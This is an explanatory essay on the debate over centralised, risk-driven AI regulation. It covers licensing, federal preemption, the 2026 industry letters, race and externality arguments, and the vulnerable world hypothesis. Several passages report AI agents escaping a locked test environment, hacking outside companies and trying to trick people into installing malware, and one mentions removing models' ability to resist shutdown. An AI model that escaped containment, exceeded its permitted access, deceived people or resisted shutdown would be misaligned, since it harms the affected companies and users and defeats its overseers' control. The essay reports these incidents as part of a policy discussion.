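# Arguments for and against centralised, risk-driven regulation of AI

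## What is the dispute about, and who takes which side?

Artificial intelligence (AI) regulation consists of the laws, official permissions and voluntary standards that govern how companies build, release and use AI systems. Much of the dispute is about how much power to give a central authority. Some people argue that advanced AI is dangerous enough to need a central authority that can license, slow or stop its development. Others argue that such an authority would fail, serve the largest companies or become a danger itself. They want AI to stay widely available while the law deals with harms as they appear.

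AI had become an election issue in the United States by late 2026. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a law firm's briefing, cites an exit poll from the midterm congressional elections in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote. Because that figure combines the two subjects, it may include voters who were angry about a local data centre's electricity demand but had no view on whether a federal agency should license AI models.

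### The terms

Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on the scale of mass death or lasting loss of human control; existential risk is its extreme case. The worry centres on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Each contains billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, which developers set by running very large computations over data. Many companies keep the weights private and sell access to the model through a service such as ChatGPT. An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download, run and modify. Whether releasing one makes the world more dangerous depends on marginal risk, the harm a technology adds beyond what existing tools make possible.

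The dispute is partly about when to restrict a new technology. Under the precautionary principle, serious possible harm can justify restrictions before anyone has proven it, whereas permissionless innovation means the law allows the technology until somebody has shown harm. Licensing, which requires official permission before building or releasing a model, follows the precautionary principle. Lawmakers can decide which developers to cover by setting a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which legal duties apply. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in the House of Representatives, would cover only developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

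Under centralised regulation, one authority makes or enforces the rules for a whole industry, country or group of countries. In the United States, this can happen through preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. A milder form, floor preemption, leaves stricter state laws in place. Critics of central authorities often predict regulatory capture, in which an industry steers its regulator to benefit itself.

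### From the statements of 2023 to the elections of 2026

In 2023 Elon Musk, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and others signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in frontier AI development, as Gizmodo later recalled. The chief executives of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement, which TIME printed in full, that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. That year a group of researchers, many with ties to OpenAI and Google, proposed licensing in a white paper called *Frontier AI Regulation*, and Howard (2023) responded at length in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*. In 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, a bill to place safety duties on developers of the largest models, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. In 2025 a federal budget bill included a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws until the Senate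 removed it by 99 votes to 1 on July 1. On December 11 President Donald Trump signed an executive order for a Justice Department task force whose sole job is to challenge those laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). Meanwhile, more than 50,000 people signed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public accepts it, according to the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit behind the 2023 extinction statement. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked at least two outside companies, which Axios treated as a turning point in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Three days later NVIDIA and 24 other organisations published a letter in favour of open-weight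 models, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). On July 28 more than 1,200 employees of frontier companies published "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build the means to slow development. Leaders of some of the largest AI companies called for a slower pace in September, as Reuters noted in *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). In November voters gave Democrats both chambers of Congress, by at least 259 to 173 in the House and by 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

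### Four things "centralised" can mean

People who agree about one kind of centralisation often disagree about another, so it helps to keep four of them apart.

The plainest form of centralised regulation is a single licensing authority. Howard attacks a scheme in which a newcomer would need permission before developing a model as good as the current best. The United States has no such system in law, but in the summer of 2026 it had something close to one in practice. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes how Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and how OpenAI had to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6 after officials judged its capabilities similar. According to Nolan, officials did this with few rules and little transparency. A government can evidently get much of the effect of licensing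 without a licensing law or the safeguards one might contain.

Replacing fifty state rules with one national rule is a separate matter, because it determines who writes the rule but not how strict it is. On March 20, 2026, the White House proposed a "minimally burdensome national standard", but Congress could also override the states with a demanding one. A national rule doesn't need a licensing office either, since courts could enforce it after the fact.

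"Centralised" can also describe a market in which very few developers are able, or have permission, to build frontier models. This can happen without a regulator, since cost alone excludes most of the world. In 2023 Howard estimated that training a competitive model cost about $100 million. He argues that licensing would exclude even more developers, because nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose model will never do harm, just as no manufacturer could guarantee it of a computer or a pen. If a regulator insisted on that guarantee, companies could comply only by locking up the full model and offering the public a narrow service built on it. A few firms would then hold full access and the power that goes with it. The weak step in this argument is the assumption that a regulator would demand a guarantee. It could instead ask for reasonable precautions, as US senators were discussing in September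 2026, and that standard would not by itself require every model to be offered only as a service. But the worry about concentration does not depend on licensing. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski (2026) makes the same complaint about companies acting alone, arguing that one that controls access to the frontier can start to see itself as the technology's governor.

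In its widest sense, centralised regulation means a single international regulator. Gizmodo reported that in June 2026 OpenAI joined Anthropic in calling for an international AI watchdog. The employee proposal "Pacing the Frontier" calls only for an international effort to develop tools for setting the pace of AI development, and names no organisation to hold them.

### Fear and centralisation are separate questions

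Someone can fear catastrophe and still prefer that many governments make the rules, or want one central rule for unrelated reasons, such as the cost of complying with fifty different laws. Proposals differ on both whether rules should be made centrally and whether they are motivated by fear of catastrophe, and all four combinations exist.

| | One central authority or rule | No central authority |
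|---|---|---|
| **Fear of severe harm is the main motive** | A licensing regime for frontier models (the white paper *Frontier AI Regulation*, 2023) | State AI safety laws (California, New York and Illinois) |
| **Other motives lead** | A single, light national standard that overrides the states (the White House framework, March 2026) | Open release with few rules (the "Open Weights" letter, July 2026) |

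The state laws are risk-driven but not centralised, a combination that a quick account of the dispute tends to miss. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, describes three states with laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The laws' sponsors are plainly afraid. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026) points to AI agents that had hacked companies and tried to trick people into installing malicious software. It urges the laboratories to agree immediately on a pacing framework that third parties could verify, and adds that this would not replace state, federal or international action. The table therefore classes the sponsors by the laws they passed, though they might well welcome a central authority too.

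The White House framework, by contrast, would centralise rulemaking to make the rules lighter. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group that opposes the framework, called it "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems".

NVIDIA and its fellow signatories support open release but grant that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because a developer loses control of them on release and modified versions are hard to trace. They conclude that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that lawmakers should avoid premature restrictions.

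In practice, negotiators combine these positions. Reuters described Senate talks on whether the commerce secretary should be able to demand proof of reasonable precautions and send in auditors, what role federal courts should have when the government wants to block a model, and whether to bar states from enforcing some of their own laws. A senator might vote for that package out of fear of AI or to get a single set of rules nationwide. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, would instead divide the work by subject, giving the federal government the catastrophic risks that cross state lines and leaving fraud, deepfakes and children's online safety to the states.

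### The four groups

Advocates of central control want one authority over AI because they fear severe harm. *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an essay in Common Dreams, argues that insurance, bonds and compensation funds depend on somebody being able to pay for harm afterwards. Because nobody can pay for a catastrophe, it argues, the law has to act beforehand through licensing, independent testing and a power to halt. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar go further in a September 2026 bill that would pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to protect the public from AI risks.

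Advocates of openness want AI to be widely available, with light restrictions on its development. They expect most people to use it to create and protect, and they think many independent researchers will find more flaws than a few companies can. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) also warns of "digital feudalism" if concern about speculative risks keeps the best models behind paywalls. Advocates of openness can still favour other kinds of regulation. Howard, for example, supports rules on high-risk uses.

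A third group fears catastrophe but also distrusts central power. In *Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power*, Asawa and Gonzalez object that the AI community is splitting between two bad outcomes, in which either a few laboratories hold the power or powerful open models spread without adequate oversight. They want both safety and decentralised innovation. This goal is attractive but hard to achieve, since most methods of stopping a dangerous model give someone the authority to stop it.

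The last group rejects how the debate is framed. In *Big Tech's Debate Over "Open" and "Safe" AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned*, an opinion article in the news outlet Truthout, Scott (2026) reads the two letters of July 2026 as plans for different levels of the same industry. On this reading, open-weight models would spread AI through the economy, a few companies would help write the rules for the most powerful systems, and ownership would not change.

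### Do both industry camps serve corporate power?

Scott supports this reading by arguing that downloading an open-weight model gives people less than open source would. The Open Source Initiative's standard definition also requires the complete training code and detailed information about the training data, and most developers of open-weight models withhold both. Even if they disclosed everything, a few suppliers would still control the chips and data centres. NVIDIA, Amazon, Microsoft and Google lead those markets, and all four signed the "Open Weights" letter. Scott also asks who would decide when development must slow, and what would stop the largest laboratories from shaping rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. He objects that the signatories of both letters overlook the workers who label data and moderate content, and that talk of future catastrophe can draw attention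 away from the harm AI already does through surveillance, policing and war.

The two camps overlap. OpenAI is on the list of more than 270 "Open Weights" signatories that Microsoft published in August 2026, and it also endorsed "Pacing the Frontier". According to Axios, its chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that the company had helped shape the second letter's language. Google and Meta signed the first letter as companies, while senior employees signed the second. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down* reports that Meta's chief scientist signed on the same day that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, complained that rival laboratories' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom". Anthropic backed only "Pacing the Frontier", though Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, quotes its statement that it "has never advocated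 for a ban on open-weights models".

A company can sign both without contradicting itself. The pacing letter is a request for the option to slow frontier development later, and a company can want that option while favouring wide access to existing models. The two aims would conflict if open-weight developers reached the frontier, because a slowdown would then have to apply to them too.

Commercial interest explains part of the pattern. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* notes that a chipmaker such as NVIDIA gains from every additional model, while companies that sell access to closed models could have smaller margins if AI becomes a commodity. OpenAI is one large exception, since it sells mostly closed models but still signed.

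Scott wrongly writes that companies did not formally endorse the pacing letter. The blogger thezvi reproduces statements of support from OpenAI and Anthropic in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, and their support strengthens Scott's argument. The larger problem with his argument is that a company's profit from a claim gives outsiders reason to check it, but no reason to think it false. Scott himself accepts that coordinated restraint may be necessary and that nobody can fully retrieve model weights after release, so his argument leaves the factual dispute about danger unchanged.

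Scott's critique also fits the two letters better than it fits some others who share their aims. The Common Dreams essay calls on Congress to impose licensing and liability on AI companies before they may sell shares to the public, and the Sanders–Casar bill would halt the companies' most advanced work. Both proposals would limit corporate power, though neither would transfer ownership to workers or the public, the change Scott finds missing.

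## Why would fear of catastrophe call for a central authority?

Fear of catastrophe justifies a central authority only if AI developers would take too much risk when left to decide for themselves. Advocates of central control have to explain why they would, since the people who run AI companies would suffer in a catastrophe too and know their own models better than any official does. Advocates usually give four reasons: a developer would suffer only part of the harm from a disaster, each developer fears losing to its rivals if it slows down alone, one reckless developer can undo the care of all the others, and some kinds of harm are irreversible. How much authority these reasons justify depends on which of them hold.

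### Who pays for a disaster

An externality is a cost that falls on people who had no part in the decision, such as the harm factory smoke does to neighbours. An AI catastrophe would be an extreme case, because a company can't lose more than everything it owns. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company worth $1 trillion could earn $30 billion by releasing a model that has a 1% chance of causing $20 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $200 billion, but the company's own expected loss is at most $10 billion. The company can therefore expect to profit from releasing the model, even if the public would be better off waiting.

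Courts can correct this for ordinary harms by making the company pay. They cannot collect $20 trillion from a company worth $1 trillion, which is why the Common Dreams essay calls for the law to intervene before a catastrophe. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also thinks liability is insufficient. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi quotes him as wanting regulation in addition to existing liability, so companies would still be responsible for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care.

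The argument is incomplete because a developer doesn't collect all the benefits of its model either. If users in the example gained an extra $200 billion from cheaper services and faster medical research, the total benefit would exceed the expected damage, and waiting would be the mistake. The externality therefore makes a company's own calculations a poor guide for the public, but it doesn't necessarily lead the company to take too much risk. That is a good reason for someone outside the company to check those calculations. An insurer or a court could do this for moderate harms, but a disaster larger than any company's assets requires a body that can act in advance.

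### Why companies rarely slow down alone

Axios described the laboratories' position as a prisoner's dilemma. In such a dilemma, two companies would both rather slow down together than race each other, but each would do best by racing while the other slows, and worst by slowing while the other races. Each is better off racing whatever the other does, so both race and end up worse off than if both had slowed down.

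*Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, quotes several of the people involved describing their own situation this way. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he would support a pause if he knew other countries and companies had also paused, and Amodei said he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down on similar terms. Such remarks are easy to make, since the condition may never be met, but they are what one would expect from people caught in a race.

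Developers can end up in a race even if none of them is greedy. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the example of the atomic bomb. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, but calculations showed that it would not. Bostrom asks what would have happened if they had shown a 1% chance and ten more years of study could have settled the matter. The project's leaders would have wanted to wait, but they would also have feared that Hitler might not, and they might have tested the bomb anyway. A company that cared only about the public could reason in the same way about a less careful competitor. Making companies pay for the harm they cause would not stop this kind of race.

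The evidence for the race is strong but incomplete, because companies do sometimes slow down on their own. Anthropic postponed the initial training of its next model from November 2026 to January 2027 to improve security and alignment (making a model behave as its developers intend). According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), it had also moved dozens of technical employees to safety and related work and was moving more than 100 others. Altman said that the July hacking incident had forced OpenAI to pause its own training. Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* says that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had all promised to stop or delay work that outran their safeguards, and claims that none had taken meaningful steps to keep that promise. That claim is too strong, given OpenAI's pause. Even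 so, a company that can delay training by six weeks may be unable to delay it by a year.

Amodei also thinks competition can improve safety, which he calls a "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, and that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He admits that this works best for a company in the lead, and that leading also speeds up the whole field. But thezvi thinks the safety gains don't justify the faster pace, because even the best current practice seems to him "woefully inadequate".

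To escape a prisoner's dilemma, the players need a promise that somebody can enforce. This doesn't necessarily require a regulator with wide powers, since a contract might be enough in another industry. But competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products, so even a voluntary slowdown could need the government's permission.

### One careless developer among many

If each of *n* developers independently has a chance *p* of causing a catastrophe, the chance that all of them avoid it is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. The values of *p* below are illustrative, since nobody knows the real ones.

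| Number of developers | Chance that each causes a catastrophe | Chance of at least one catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% |
| 5 | 2% | 9.6% |
| 50 | 2% | 64% |
| 5 | 0.4% | 2% |
| 5 | 0.5% for four of them, 10% for the fifth | 11.8% |

A risk that looks tolerable in one company becomes alarming when fifty companies take it. Advocates of central control also put little faith in voluntary standards, because the developer that most needs to change is the least likely to volunteer. Suppose four developers run a risk of 0.5% each and a fifth runs a risk of 10%. If the careful four eliminated their risk, the total would fall only from 11.8% to 10%. Forcing the fifth to halve its risk would reduce the total to 6.9%.

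The formula's weakest assumption is that developers' failures are independent. Frontier companies build similar models with similar methods, so the same hidden flaw could appear in all of them. In the extreme case, where either every model fails or none does, five developers are no more dangerous than one, and the total risk stays at 2%. Limiting the number of developers would then not reduce the risk, though forcing all of them to fix the flaw would reduce it greatly. But each new rival also gives the others a reason to hurry, so *p* may rise as *n* rises, in which case the formula would understate the danger of having many developers.

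Amodei objects to treating *p* as fixed. He rejects the picture of AI development as a roll of "grim cosmic dice", because the risk depends on how carefully people build the technology. He adds that well-made AI may be one of the best defences against AI that others make carelessly, in which case another careful developer could lower the total risk. If a regulator could cut the risk at each of five developers from 2% to 0.4%, the total would fall to about 2%, roughly the same as if the regulator closed four of them. The calculation therefore supports binding safety standards at least as well as it supports a monopoly.

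A monopoly could even increase the risk of catastrophe. If the one permitted developer had more than a 9.6% chance of causing one, the public would be safer with the original five. Without rivals, the developer would have less reason to hurry, but it would also have no competitors whose better safety record might embarrass it, and independent researchers would have no other frontier model to compare with its own. An authority that permits a single developer is betting that monopoly will not make that developer almost five times as dangerous. If the 2% risk is annual, even one developer has a 64% chance of causing a catastrophe within fifty years, so the authority would have to keep reducing *p* however few developers it allowed.

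### Harm that nobody can reverse

Societies usually make technology safer by letting it fail and then fixing it. Bostrom gives the example of Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb test in 1954. Scientists expected an explosion of about 6 megatons, and no more than 8, but it reached 15 because they had wrongly assumed that only one of the two forms of lithium in the bomb would contribute to the reaction. Fallout poisoned nearby islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. The scientists could correct this mistake afterwards, but a similar one in the earlier calculation of whether a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere would have left nobody alive to correct it.

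The argument for a central authority applies only to AI harms that can't be reversed. A company can withdraw a faulty service, but it can't retrieve a model that strangers have downloaded, and nobody could undo a lasting loss of human control. Anyone making this argument must also account for the permanent harm from delay. Amodei recalls that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. Bostrom says that stopping all technological development would itself be an existential catastrophe, because it would mean permanent stagnation.

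Irreversibility matters most when institutions are slow. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares legislatures to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello, and notes that in four years AI models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. Bostrom worries that a dangerous discovery could leave governments only days or hours to respond. If so, they would have to build the means of control before they had proof that they needed them. But a government could use the same reasoning to justify almost any power.

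### What a regulator would do

Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, turned these general worries into a job description. They named three problems that set frontier models apart from most products:

- **Unexpected capabilities.** Developers cannot fully predict what a model will be able to do, and may discover a dangerous ability only after training or release.
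- **Deployment safety.** Users find ways around safeguards, so a developer can't reliably prevent misuse of a model that it has put into service.
- **Proliferation.** Dangerous capabilities spread, because people can steal or publish a finished model and competitors can reproduce it.

These problems explain why lighter remedies might fail. Lawmakers can't list the abilities to forbid if nobody knows which ones will emerge. They can't count on developers' safeguards to prevent misuse if users keep defeating them. And they can't rely on a recall, as they would for a faulty car, once copies of a model have spread.

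Anderljung and colleagues propose three kinds of tool. Safety standards would set out what developers should do, such as assessing risks before release, inviting outside experts to examine the model, using the results to decide how to release it, and watching for new dangers afterwards. Visibility requirements would make developers register with the government and report on their work, so that officials know who is building what. Compliance tools would ensure that developers follow the standards. These range from self-regulation to a supervisor with powers of enforcement, and licensing is only the strongest of them. Howard's criticism of licensing, described in the previous section, therefore leaves much of their proposal unaffected.

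Some regulatory tools require the public to take more on trust than others. A licence is useful only if officials know what makes a model safe, because otherwise they must either refuse everyone or approve anyone with the right paperwork, whereas a reporting duty is useful even without that knowledge. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) suggests that the law could require developers to test models for dangerous capabilities, or to estimate how likely and how severe the main risks are. But thezvi, who wants stronger regulation than Amodei does, doubts that anyone can write such a duty so that a reluctant company couldn't game it. He claims that Anthropic already keeps one safety document to satisfy SB 53, California's frontier AI law, and another that reflects its real policy. If he is right, the standards need the most work, and a licensing office that opened before they existed would have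 little to enforce.

### Bostrom's vulnerable world

Bostrom makes a broader argument about technology, with AI as one example. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, and some grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world changes how it governs itself. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a drop of more than half in world economic output lasting over a decade.

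He thinks the world might have to leave its "semi-anarchic" condition, which has three features. States cannot reliably stop individuals from committing terrible crimes. The world has no dependable way to make states cooperate when their security is at stake. And people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them too.

A technology could cause a catastrophe in several ways. It might put mass destruction within reach of almost anyone, as nuclear weapons would have done if people could make them from a battery, some metal and a sheet of glass. It might give powerful states a reason to strike first. It might give millions of people a reason to do small harms that add up to a disaster, as carbon emissions would if global warming were much more severe. Or it might carry a hidden danger that even careful people miss. AI could fit several of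 these patterns. A widely available model that helps people make biological weapons resembles the easily made bomb, and the race between developers resembles the pressure on states to strike first.

Bostrom arrives at two general solutions by elimination. He calls a general halt to invention unrealistic and ruinous, though he favours delaying dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. He also argues that changing people's motives would help little against weapons that anyone can make, because a sufficiently destructive weapon needs only one person willing to use it. He estimates that halving the number of such people might reduce the risk by only 5% or 10%.

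Bostrom describes two solutions. One is preventive policing good enough to stop nearly every attempt at mass destruction. He imagines everyone wearing a "freedom tag", a collar with cameras and microphones. AI would scan the recordings and alert a human officer to suspicious activity. He calculates that the system would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world output. The other solution is global governance strong enough to make states cooperate against their immediate interests, since policing at home can't stop a government that wants to strike first. Some technologies, such as an easily made pandemic virus, would call for both, because a single country that refused to watch its citizens could endanger everyone.

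He considers the hypothesis an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to feel confident that it is false. He also declines to judge whether the benefits of such powers would outweigh the dangers, which include despots whose subjects could no longer overthrow them and a world government that adopts a bad ideology and never permits an alternative. The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable and warns against relying too much on governance.

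The hypothesis is also less useful for AI policy than its fame suggests, because it is close to true by definition that a world would need another form of government if its present one led to ruin. The practical dispute is whether AI would create such a world and whether narrower measures would be enough. Bostrom accepts that limiting access to special equipment can work when the equipment is scarce. Frontier training currently needs expensive chips in large data centres, so a government could supervise it by watching a few companies and leaving everyone else alone. If dangerous models became cheap enough to train at home, this would no longer work, and something closer to Bostrom's collar might be the only way to stop people from building them. The case for a modest central authority therefore depends partly on how long frontier AI stays expensive to train.

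### From a request for tools to a ban

The proposals of 2026 ask for very different amounts of power. "Pacing the Frontier", the employees' letter of July, asks for the least, seeking only the means of slowing down. According to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026), these would include both technical and governance tools. The signatories' reason is that leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, and nobody can say how much this would speed up progress. Willison counted 1,324 signatures by early August, including that of OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

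The letter's argument depends on the race, because a company that could safely slow down alone would not need international tools. It would hold without the externality, since even a public-spirited company might fear a careless rival. It also doesn't require believing that catastrophe is likely. Someone who thinks a slowdown will probably never be necessary could still want the option, just as people buy fire insurance without expecting a fire.

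In September Amodei went further and asked for an actual slowdown. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives two reasons: AI has begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and the July incident suggested that a more capable group of misaligned agents could do enormous damage. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. Now he believes that an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk. His plan has three steps:

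1. Each frontier company gives independent evaluators access similar to an employee's, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic committed itself to this without waiting for others.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes coordination difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

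Outside evaluators address the externality, because a company with a financial reason to cut corners can't be relied on to judge its own safety. They would be worth having even if every possible harm were reversible and no rivals were racing. They also make the agreements in the later steps credible, but only if they have enough access. According to thezvi, companies have so far given them less access than an employee has, partly to protect trade secrets. The case for agreements between companies and between countries depends on the race, and the case for the international agreement also rests on the fear that one careless country could undo the benefits of everyone else's restraint.

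By November Amodei wanted some of this in law. Mynavi News reports that he would let the authorities block the training, internal use or release of a model that posed unacceptable risks. He would also require a company to wait 60 to 90 days, which the regulator could extend, before using a much more capable model to improve the next one. Anthropic is testing a 14-day version. This would be a strong central authority, though Amodei would let states pass stricter laws in most areas. A power to block training as well as release makes sense only if a model can do serious harm inside the company that built it. The case for the waiting period depends less on irreversible harm, because the wait would also give researchers time to find ordinary faults.

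Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* summarises a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules and a system for reviewing models. The agency, with a seat in the president's cabinet, would monitor frontier models throughout their life, supervise the removal of dangerous abilities such as resisting shutdown, and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence. People who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face the "corporate death penalty". Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) noted that the sponsors had not released the bill's full text when they announced it on September 3, and that its support in Congress was unclear.

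The summary defines superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so, and also includes systems capable of disempowering humanity. The sponsors' press release instead describes systems that "surpass human intelligence". Under the summary's definition, a prosecutor could argue that the ban covers some existing models because they already match most people at many tasks. That ban would be far broader than one on machines that nobody can control.

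The argument for a permanent ban assumes that losing control of a superintelligence would be irreversible and that a single reckless developer could cause it. If one uncontrolled superintelligence would be enough to end human control, no exception to the ban would be safe. The argument doesn't depend on a race between developers, because it would apply equally to a single company working without hurry. It is weakest against someone who shares Amodei's view that careful developers can make the risk very small. That person has reason to regulate superintelligence strictly but not to ban it permanently.

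A national ban would not bind other countries, so Sanders and Casar would also make it US policy to seek international agreements, coordination with allies and export controls that prevent superintelligence anywhere. A treaty to halt development would be the fullest form of this idea. The case for a treaty depends more than the case for any other proposal on the arguments about the race and the weakest actor, since one government that refused to join could continue alone. It does not depend on companies ignoring the harm they impose on others, because even governments that cared deeply about their own citizens would need the treaty if they distrusted one another.

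The history of nuclear weapons offers both some support for such a treaty and some reason for caution. Bostrom argues that treaties and efforts against proliferation are part of the reason only nine states have nuclear weapons and no private group is believed to have had any. Yet decades of negotiation achieved only limited disarmament, even though both superpowers accepted that the danger was real. If states agreed to halt superintelligence before anyone had built it, none would have to give up something it already had, so the halt would be more like the effort to stop nuclear weapons from spreading, which was more successful than disarmament. But inspectors would need enough access to find hidden training runs, and Bostrom warns that one reluctant country can delay an agreement for decades.

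Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build it first, its benefits are great, and he believes people can build it safely. thezvi asks whether he would accept a pause that included every relevant party. A treaty binding all countries would remove the worry about authoritarian states, but it would not persuade someone who thinks that AI can be developed safely and that sick people need its results.

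## How much evidence of danger should lawmakers need before they act?

Nobody can run an experiment to find out whether advanced AI will cause a catastrophe, so lawmakers have to decide before the evidence is complete. The two sides disagree about who should have to prove their case. Bengio, in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, wants very strong evidence before anyone concludes there is nothing to worry about. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, put the burden on the people who want restrictions. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that a democratic state should not limit freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. This disagreement matters a great deal because the evidence is too thin to settle the question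 either way.

### Weak and strong precaution

The precautionary principle has a weak form and a strong one. Governments adopted a weak form in the 1992 Rio Declaration, agreeing that a lack of full scientific certainty was no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Lawmakers who follow it still have to judge whether each measure is worth its cost. Under the strong form, nobody may do something new until they have shown that it is safe. This would stop companies from training frontier models, because no company can rule out catastrophe.

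The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong form of the precautionary principle forbids both action and inaction. Suppose a regulator blocks a model because it might help someone build a weapon. If the model might also have helped researchers find a medicine, blocking it also risks serious harm, and nobody has proven that decision safe. A regulator who took the principle literally could neither approve the model nor block it. Sunstein thinks people overlook this problem because they notice only some of the risks, often those of the new technology and not those of doing without it.

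Sunstein defends a narrower rule for catastrophes. It relies on a distinction between risk, where people can estimate how likely each outcome is, and uncertainty, where they can't. When lawmakers face a risk, they can weigh costs against benefits in the usual way. When they face uncertainty and one possible outcome is catastrophic, he thinks it can be reasonable to follow the maximin rule, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. He would still count the cost of the precaution, since a ruinous precaution could be worse than the danger.

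Maximin favours restricting AI if the worst results of restriction are slower growth and later cures, which are less terrible than extinction. But restriction might also lead to catastrophe. Amodei fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first, and Narayanan and Kapoor believe that restricting development would probably increase existential risk. If either fear is realistic, lawmakers would have to judge which catastrophe is more likely, and maximin appealed to them only because they couldn't judge such likelihoods. Sunstein's rule is therefore more useful for modest measures that are unlikely to cause a disaster, such as a duty to report accidents.

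### The case for waiting

Adam Thierer, a policy analyst at the R Street Institute, a think tank, made the best-known case for allowing inventions by default in his book *Permissionless Innovation* (2014). He makes an exception where there is a compelling case that an invention will bring serious harm, which puts him closer to weak precaution than the book's title suggests. He and a cautious regulator could agree on the rule and disagree only about whether the case against AI is compelling.

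Basharzad, writing for the Foundation for Economic Education, says governments should do nothing about AI until there is clear evidence of widespread economic harm. He was answering economists who wanted immediate intervention. Waiting is defensible for the harms he had in mind, because unemployment appears in official statistics and a government can respond once it does. Waiting is harder to defend for an irreversible catastrophe, since clear evidence might not appear until the catastrophe has happened.

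Thierer also co-wrote *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* (Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley, 2024), which argues that public alarm is a poor guide. The paper comes from the Abundance Institute, which favours rapid technological progress. It defines a technopanic as an intense public, political and academic response to a new technology. The paper accepts that AI can pose real threats, but argues that frightening rhetoric crowds out careful debate and pushes politicians towards extreme measures. It also argues that the media and AI companies gain from alarm. An editor at the Guardian found that an article on the worst AI scenarios had five times as many readers as one on the best, and companies benefit because a dangerous product sounds like a powerful one. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, has spent nearly half a billion dollars on training people to prevent "rogue AI". The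 signatures on the 2023 pause letter also exaggerate the fear of extinction, since most of the signatories whom researchers interviewed did not expect the apocalypse that parts of the letter described.

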